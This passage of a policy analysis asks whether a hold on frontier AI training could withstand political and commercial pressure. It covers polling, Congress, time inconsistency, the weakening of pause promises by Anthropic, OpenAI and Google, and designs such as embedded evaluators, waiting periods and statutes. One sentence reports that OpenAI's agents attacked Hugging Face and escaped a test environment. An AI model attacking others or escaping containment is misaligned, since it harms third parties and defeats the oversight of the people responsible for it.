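Congress could also put a restriction in a spending or defence bill that the president wants to sign, as it did with nuclear testing in 1992. It can hold up his nominees and make companies testify under oath. Hearings might reveal how well safeguards work, and if they prove weak enough, some Republicans could change their votes.

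In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards light regulation. That seems the most likely outcome. The White House Accord already commits six companies to outside audits, and its signatories accepted that the measures might later become law, so Trump would find it hard to denounce a bill requiring audits and incident reports. He might accept a power to block the release of dangerous models if the bill also preempted state AI laws. A federal law that stops training seems unlikely before 2029 unless there is a disaster.

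The same obstacles would protect a hold once it became law. Opponents would also need 60 senators and the president's signature to repeal it. They would find it easier to underfund the agency in charge, or to insist on an expiry date from the start.

### What people say about slowing AI

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they want AI to advance more carefully, but the results depend heavily on the choice the question offers.

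| Poll | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 1,001 voters | Slow down AI development or speed it up | 72 per cent slow down, 8 per cent speed up |
| Gallup, April and May 2025 | 3,128 adults | Keep rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80 per cent keep rules, 9 per cent go faster |
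| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | Several policies for superhuman AI, from fast development to a ban | 64 per cent against development now or ever, 5 per cent for fast, unregulated development |

The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute campaign for restrictions, but Gallup does not, and it got a similar result. The 64 per cent includes people who would allow superhuman AI once scientists had shown it to be safe. None of the three questions mentioned China or a fall in share prices, and the polls all predate the events of 2026.

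A later Quinnipiac poll found that 91 per cent of Americans wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI, and that 74 per cent did not trust the leaders of AI companies (Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*). "Guardrails" could mean anything from warning labels to a ban, so the 91 per cent includes many people who would oppose a pause. The distrust is more informative, because a company that ended its own hold and said the danger had passed would not be widely believed.

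People who tell a pollster they want slower AI progress also won't necessarily vote on the issue. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, hardly anyone mentioned AI, while many mentioned prices or the economy. In a hypothetical group of 100 voters, 70 want slower progress and 20 want faster. If two of the 70 and four of the 20 would change their vote over it, a politician who slows AI down loses more votes than they gain, even though voters favour slowing it by more than three to one.

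AI had become more prominent as a political issue by the end of 2026, but largely because of older concerns. Hickenlooper's letter listed "affordability, accountability, and AI safety", in that order. It described young people who couldn't find a first job, families worried about energy bills and farmers worried about water before mentioning the risk of a catastrophe. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, put more weight on loss of control, which he said was why voters hated AI.

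A hold on training would do little for most of those concerns. Existing models could keep replacing junior staff, and existing data centres would use as much electricity as before. Voters who supported a hold to protect jobs might be disappointed within a year, without having changed their minds about safety.

### What would turn voters against a hold

A recession is the most obvious danger. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms, which Smith links to expectations of a more demanding Congress. If shares fell further once a hold began, opponents could easily blame the hold. But the richest tenth of American households own most of the country's shares, so many voters would feel a crash only if it led to job losses or damaged their pensions.

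The politics of employment are less predictable. Construction workers would lose jobs if companies stopped building data centres, and their unions would complain loudly. Office workers who blame AI for redundancies might see a hold as protection. A president would probably face organised anger in a few districts and vague approval elsewhere, which is the situation Olson described.

A Chinese advance would put the most pressure on Democrats like Slotkin, who want restraint but also want to stay ahead of China. If a Chinese company released a model that was plainly better than every American one, they would have to choose between the two. Some might call for stricter export controls instead of a restart, though controls take time to work. A release in October 2028 would do more harm to a hold than the same release in the spring of 2027.

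The remaining threat to a hold on scaling is a lack of accidents, because accidents would be the best argument for keeping it. After a year without any, voters would still see the hold's drawbacks but not the disasters it had prevented.

### How fast alarm fades after an accident

Pollsters asked Americans the same question about offshore drilling before, during and after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. The Pew Research Center found that 63 per cent favoured more drilling in February 2010, two months before the rig exploded. In June, with oil still pouring into the Gulf of Mexico, only 44 per cent did. By March 2011 support had recovered to 57 per cent.

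In May 2010 the government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the order in June, officials issued a new one in July, and they lifted it in October, about seven weeks early. Much of the pressure came from Louisiana, which had suffered from the spill but also depended on drilling jobs. Only five months after the explosion, Louisiana senator Mary Landrieu, a Democrat like President Obama, began holding up the confirmation of his budget director to get drilling started again.

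Opinion on guns has followed a similar course. In 2011, 43 per cent of Americans told Gallup that they wanted stricter laws on gun sales. This rose to 58 per cent in December 2012, days after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, and fell to 49 per cent by October 2013. In April 2013, a majority of senators voted for wider background checks on gun buyers, but the proposal fell six votes short of the 60 it needed.

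If concern about AI faded at the same rate, most of the late-2026 rise would be gone by the end of 2027, before a slow Congress had finished a difficult bill. But concern about AI may not follow the same pattern as concern about oil or guns. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and escaped from a test environment again in September, and a run of critical software flaws followed in October. Incidents every few months could keep people concerned, or people could get used to them, especially if nobody died.

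A law passed quickly in response to public alarm can outlast public support for it. In the summer of 2011, a few months after the Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany's parliament voted to close all the country's nuclear power stations by the end of 2022. An energy crisis delayed the last closures only until April 2023, although by then most Germans told pollsters they opposed the phase-out.

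## Whether commitments can be written to withstand pressure

Germany's nuclear phase-out outlasted public support partly because parliament had made it law. Most promises to hold back AI lack that protection because the companies that made them can rewrite them.

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that the best promise to make today may be one its maker will later prefer to break. Economists call this *time inconsistency*. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams there. Once people have moved in, protecting them is worth the expense, so the government builds the dams, even if it meant what it said and has learned nothing new. People who expect this build houses there despite the announcement.

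### A promise in two periods

Suppose an AI developer promises this year to pause training if a model turns out to be dangerous before its safeguards are ready. Customers, employees and officials who believe the promise trust the company more, which is worth 3 to it (all numbers here are invented). There is a 20 per cent chance that such a model arrives next year. If one does, the company would lose 10 in sales and competitive position by pausing and would value the extra safety at 6, so keeping the promise would leave it 4 worse off.

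When it makes the promise, the company expects to lose 20 per cent of 4, or 0.8, by keeping it. The promise is still worth making, with a net gain of 3 − 0.8 = 2.2. But by the time a dangerous model arrives, the company has already had the benefit of being trusted. Breaking the promise is then worth 10 and keeping it 6, so the company carries on training. Outsiders who can work this out will not believe the promise, so the company gains nothing by making it.

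A penalty of more than 4 for breaking the promise would solve the problem. The company itself should want such a penalty, because people would then believe its promise. The penalty could be a fine, a wave of resignations or a loss of reputation. The company could also let someone else decide about the pause, as many governments have done by handing control of interest rates to independent central banks.

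Companies sometimes have better reasons to change a promise. This developer might learn that the model was much less dangerous than it had feared, which would reduce the value of a pause to only 1. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that has happened, and a company that just finds its promise too expensive has a strong incentive to cite new evidence.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

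Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, tied its safeguards to a series of AI Safety Levels. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was more explicit. It covered models that needed the third level of security, ASL-3, which was meant to stop most thieves but not a determined state. If Anthropic couldn't provide that security for a model at once, it would monitor the models it was pretraining. The policy stated that if one of these became as capable as the first model, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

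Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the promise. It lists safeguards that the company thinks the whole industry needs, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic now promises to delay development and release in only two situations:

- It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close to one.
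- Every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic cannot yet match them.

Anthropic's promise to delay while it is ahead lapses once the company stops believing that it has a significant lead. In terms of the rule C + R > S, it has promised to delay only while R is small.

In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) explained that danger was harder to measure than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that they were safe, but the tests didn't show that they were dangerous either. Longer laboratory trials took so long that better models arrived before the results did. US policy had meanwhile shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and the strictest security standard in a study by the research institute RAND was "currently not possible".

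The policy itself emphasizes competition from rivals, stating that if one developer paused and the others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

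Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. The Wall Street Journal attributed the policy change to competitive pressure, an explanation that Mowshowitz called oversimplified but not wrong. The Center for AI Safety's organisers raised the matter again before Anthropic's IPO.

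The new policy also took effect on the day Pete Hegseth met Amodei to demand looser terms for military use. The timing is weak evidence that the demand caused the change, because a company doesn't rewrite its whole safety policy in a day, and Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand two days later. There is no public evidence that a particular investor or customer asked for the change.

The old promise was also weaker than it looked. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that even the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its rules in an extreme emergency. In October 2024 the company widened this exception to cover any case where a rival was about to reach a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

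Anthropic's 2025 policy required, at a minimum, security that could stop state-backed thieves for any model that dramatically sped up AI progress. The 2026 policy makes that level of security a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, full records of its AI development and a risk report that outsiders review. The threshold is almost unchanged. AI meets it by fitting two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Constantin reports that by late November 2026 Anthropic had said it met this threshold, which means it had removed the stricter requirement less than nine months before that requirement would have applied.

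Time inconsistency would produce this behavior, but an honest company would do the same if it had concluded that the requirement was impossible to meet.

Anthropic delayed pretraining that November anyway. In an April update, Anthropic (2026) had made clear that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The company could therefore slow down without having promised to, but nothing in its policy would clearly have stopped it from starting on time.

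### OpenAI's exception and Google's deleted list

Under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, the company could release a model only if it rated the risk after safeguards "medium" or lower, and could continue developing it only if that risk was "high" or lower. The April 2025 version still required safeguards before OpenAI released models with dangerous abilities, and during development of the most dangerous ones. But OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

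OpenAI attached conditions to this exception. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. It would check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. It reasoned that one company's safeguards achieve less once people can get a similar system without them.

Critics saw commercial haste in the new framework. A few days before it appeared, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to do work that had once taken months, and that people familiar with the testing blamed competition. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the framework also no longer required tests of some customised versions of models. Neither complaint shows why OpenAI wrote the exception. OpenAI called for stronger safeguards when it rated Astra's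 hacking abilities Critical in September 2026.

If every developer adopted such an exception, though, one careless company could lead all the others to weaken their safeguards. Suppose most companies' safeguards score 8 out of 10 and a newcomer releases a dangerous model with a score of 2. Each of the others could drop to 3 and truthfully claim to be stricter than the newcomer. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but each company would decide for itself whether it had met that condition.

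In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google then published a list of "AI applications we will not pursue", which included weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Because this promise covered the uses of AI and not the speed of its development, it is evidence about how well promises last but not about holds on training.

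On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list and promised instead "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead.

Human-rights groups suspected that Google wanted more military work. That July it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, as did Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The suspicion is reasonable, although Google was already selling cloud services to the Pentagon while the list was in force. The employees who had won the pledge were also less able to defend it by then. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after protests against its contract with the Israeli government.

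### Does a lone promise do any good?

Anthropic and OpenAI both argued that one company's restraint achieves little if others carry on. It could even do harm. In an invented example, a careful developer adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and each of four rivals adds 2, for a total of 9. The careful developer then stops, and its customers' money helps the rivals go faster. The total rises to 10 if each rival's contribution grows to 2.5, but falls to 8.4 if each grows only to 2.1. With these numbers, the pause lowers the total risk as long as each rival's contribution grows by less than an eighth.

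The defence therefore depends on how much of the gap the rivals would fill. Anthropic argued the point in general terms and gave no figure.

Williams and Freund largely accept Anthropic's reasoning. The company could have kept its promise to pause and done so, kept it and used the exception when the time came, or dropped it openly. They prefer the open withdrawal, because a company that must stop when its model reaches a danger threshold has a strong incentive to find that the model hasn't reached it.

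Williams and Freund also argue that a real pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies a release would have much less effect. They warn that the eleven other companies with similar safety frameworks, many of them modelled on Anthropic's, could use the withdrawal as an excuse to weaken their own. They add that if rivals are the main problem, Anthropic should press harder for regulation.

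### The law Amodei wants

Amodei's essay of 30 November partly answers that last criticism. Its five principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026) explains most of the detail in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, a newsletter on the technology industry.

| Principle | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessment at the start of each frontier run | Assessment at the start | Assessment |
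| Testing and auditing | Power to block a run | Tests | Power to block |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside scrutiny | Outside scrutiny | No stop |
| Speed limit | No direct stop | 60-to-90-day wait before capabilities research | No change |
| Capability thresholds | Block without matching safeguards | Depends on whether "deployment" includes it | Block without matching safeguards |

In September Amodei suggested two ways to slow frontier AI development. The government could limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, or it could block models whose safeguards were inadequate for their abilities. He now prefers the second, because a company could then move faster by making its models safer. Parekh thinks the testing and threshold principles together come close to requiring a licence to train models, since an agency could stop a training run even when no disaster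 was imminent.

According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei suggested that Congress could give this power to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently a new name for CAISI, the government's testing office.

The agency would need a way to tell when a model's safeguards matched its abilities. Anthropic dropped its promise partly because it couldn't measure dangerous abilities well enough. Officials would have the same difficulty, while a company's lawyers argued that the evidence was too weak to justify a stop. Congress would have to decide whether training should stop or continue when results are unclear.

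### Designs meant to last

The table compares five ways of making a hold harder to abandon.

| Design | Pressure it resists | Pressure it does not resist | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Temptation to break a promise quietly | Open decision to drop the promise | The company, unless a law requires them |
| Restart conditions fixed in advance | Impatience and fading alarm | Revision before the conditions apply | The company's board |
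| Waiting period | Haste after each new model | Competition from rivals that do not wait | The company, or Congress if it is law |
| Shared capability limits | Fear of rivals that have signed | Fear of rivals that have not | Any large signatory, or a court |
| Statute | Investors and impatient executives | Hostile majority or president | Congress and the president, or a court |

#### Evaluators who can report a breach

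CyberScoop reports that METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture had evaluators inside Anthropic by the end of November. Evaluators make it harder to hide a broken promise. In the two-period example, suppose the company loses 5 if outsiders discover that it broke its promise. If the chance of discovery is 50 per cent, it expects to lose 2.5, which is less than the 4 it saves, so it breaks the promise. If evaluators raise that chance to 90 per cent, it expects to lose 4.5, so it keeps the promise.

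Evaluators can only report a breach of a promise that still exists. They would have had nothing to expose in February 2026, because Anthropic announced its policy change publicly. They also have no power to order a stop, and a company that chooses its own evaluators can pick lenient ones.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal from June 2026, would require developers to use at least one qualified independent evaluator. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, to stop developers from choosing a lenient one. The evaluators would not be allowed to have financial ties to the companies. Anthropic has taken a smaller step on its own by requiring, since April, that its Long-Term Benefit Trust approve the outside reviewers of the company's risk reports.

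#### Conditions for restarting

A restart condition works best if the company writes it before anyone knows how expensive it will be. Anthropic's 2025 policy named a security standard and required the company to establish that the standard was sufficient before training could continue. In September 2026 OpenAI promised only to be "confident" in its additional safeguards, which left it far more discretion.

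Under the policy, Anthropic would also treat a model as having crossed a danger threshold if it could not show that the model was safely below it. Under the opposite rule, the company could have carried on without extra safeguards after the same ambiguous biology tests.

Even so, the chief executive and one other official made the final judgement, and the board could change the policy. The board can still do so after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic doesn't have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect. If the old policy had required a year's notice of any change, the promise to pause would have stayed in force until February 2027, well after the company said it had reached the research threshold.

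A board could remove a notice rule too, but that would be harder if the rule were in the company's certificate of incorporation, because Delaware law normally requires a shareholder vote to change the certificate. At Anthropic, the founders hold just over half the votes on most matters, so the protection would depend largely on them.

#### Waiting periods

A waiting period begins whenever a new frontier model is ready, so nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous or argue for a delay. Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, staff can still use the new model for safety and security work.

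Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Both delays are more than twice as long as a single wait, but well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. This is because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their results don't independently confirm Eli Lifland's similar estimates.

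Anthropic's wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It could also disappear, since Parekh notes that Amodei describes his company's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

A developer could also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. If the rule covered only models at least 10 per cent more capable than the last one, three updates of 9 per cent each would produce a model almost 30 per cent better with no wait. To prevent this, the rule would have to compare each model with the last one released after a wait.

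#### Shared limits and competition law

Of these designs, only shared capability limits are aimed mainly at the fear of falling behind. But OpenAI's proposal has no inspector or penalty. Foreign companies might not join, and a signatory might make its models better at long tasks without much change in perplexity, the score OpenAI suggested.

Such an agreement might also be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and when competitors agree to limit output, American courts usually condemn the deal without asking whether it had good effects. Courts could see a promise not to build or sell models above a certain level as such a deal.

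Safety may not be an adequate defence in an antitrust case. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against it, because a group of competitors cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition is harmful. Customers who win can collect three times their losses, so a limit that cost customers $1 billion could cost the companies $3 billion.

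Some kinds of cooperation carry much less legal risk. Rivals may jointly lobby for a law, and they can usually share safety research or publish test methods that each company is free to use. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, although a favourable answer does not stop customers from suing.

The Defense Production Act goes further by giving companies a defence against antitrust claims over voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence. The first Trump administration used this provision in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment. Covering a hold on AI training would require a very broad reading of the provision, and the government could withdraw its support at any time.

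David Sacks worries about a cartel. If the leading companies set a limit just above their own best models, they would protect themselves from being overtaken. An outside body should therefore set the limit, whatever legal form the agreement takes.

#### A statute and its administrators

A law can keep a hold in place when the company changes its mind, but an election can bring in a president who wants to weaken it. How easily the president could do so depends on the details of enforcement. Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that officials cannot block models arbitrarily or in secret. The same process would slow officials who wanted to lift a hold. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's decision to scrap a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because officials had not given adequate reasons.

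Officials under pressure can weaken a hold on frontier training without repealing it, by approving almost every application to train. Central banks resist such pressure partly because their leaders serve fixed terms and the banks have their own budgets. CAISI began as part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at will. An agency in that position would protect a hold better against pressure from AI companies than against pressure from the White House.

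### The case for keeping holds reversible

A hold that nobody can end could continue after the reasons for it are gone. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he expects AI to speed up such cures. Medical researchers could still use existing models during a hold on training, but keeping the hold a year longer than necessary could still lead to deaths. Few people would know that they were missing medical advances, as with the long ban on trials of strep A vaccines.

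Safety rules can also turn out to be mistaken. Anthropic at first tested its models every three months, but found that this schedule led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly, so it changed the interval to six months. If nobody had been able to loosen the rule, Anthropic would have had to continue with the less thorough tests.

Opponents also accept a hold more readily if they know it can end. The Joint Chiefs accepted the 1963 test ban partly because the accompanying safeguards kept the country ready to resume atmospheric tests. Stockpile stewardship has since preserved much of the expertise needed for underground testing.

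Making a hold harder to end reduces the risk that it ends too early but raises the risk that it ends too late. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that ending a hold too early does 100 units of harm and keeping it too long does 20. If the chief executive can end the hold alone, there is a 40 per cent chance of ending it while it is still needed and a 5 per cent chance of keeping it when it isn't. If ending it takes an act of Congress, those chances are 10 per cent and 40 per cent.

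| Chance that the hold is still needed | Expected harm with an easy exit | Expected harm with a difficult exit |
|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent | 28.3 | 9.4 |
| 10 per cent | 4.9 | 8.2 |

With these figures, making the hold hard to end is better if the chance that it is still needed exceeds about 19 per cent. That chance should fall as researchers build better safeguards, so a well-designed hold would be hard to end at first and easier later. People who want to restart will say that the danger has passed whether or not it has, which is a good reason to let someone with no stake in the outcome decide when to end the hold.

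An automatic expiry date is a poor substitute for that judgement. The offshore drilling ban lapsed because petrol was expensive before an election, not because the risk of a spill had fallen. The rules on recombinant DNA are a better model, since the National Institutes of Health loosened them as the feared accidents failed to happen. A law on frontier AI could have an outside panel review the hold every year and let the agency end it once the panel found the safeguards adequate. The review would also make supporters of the hold explain what they were still waiting for.
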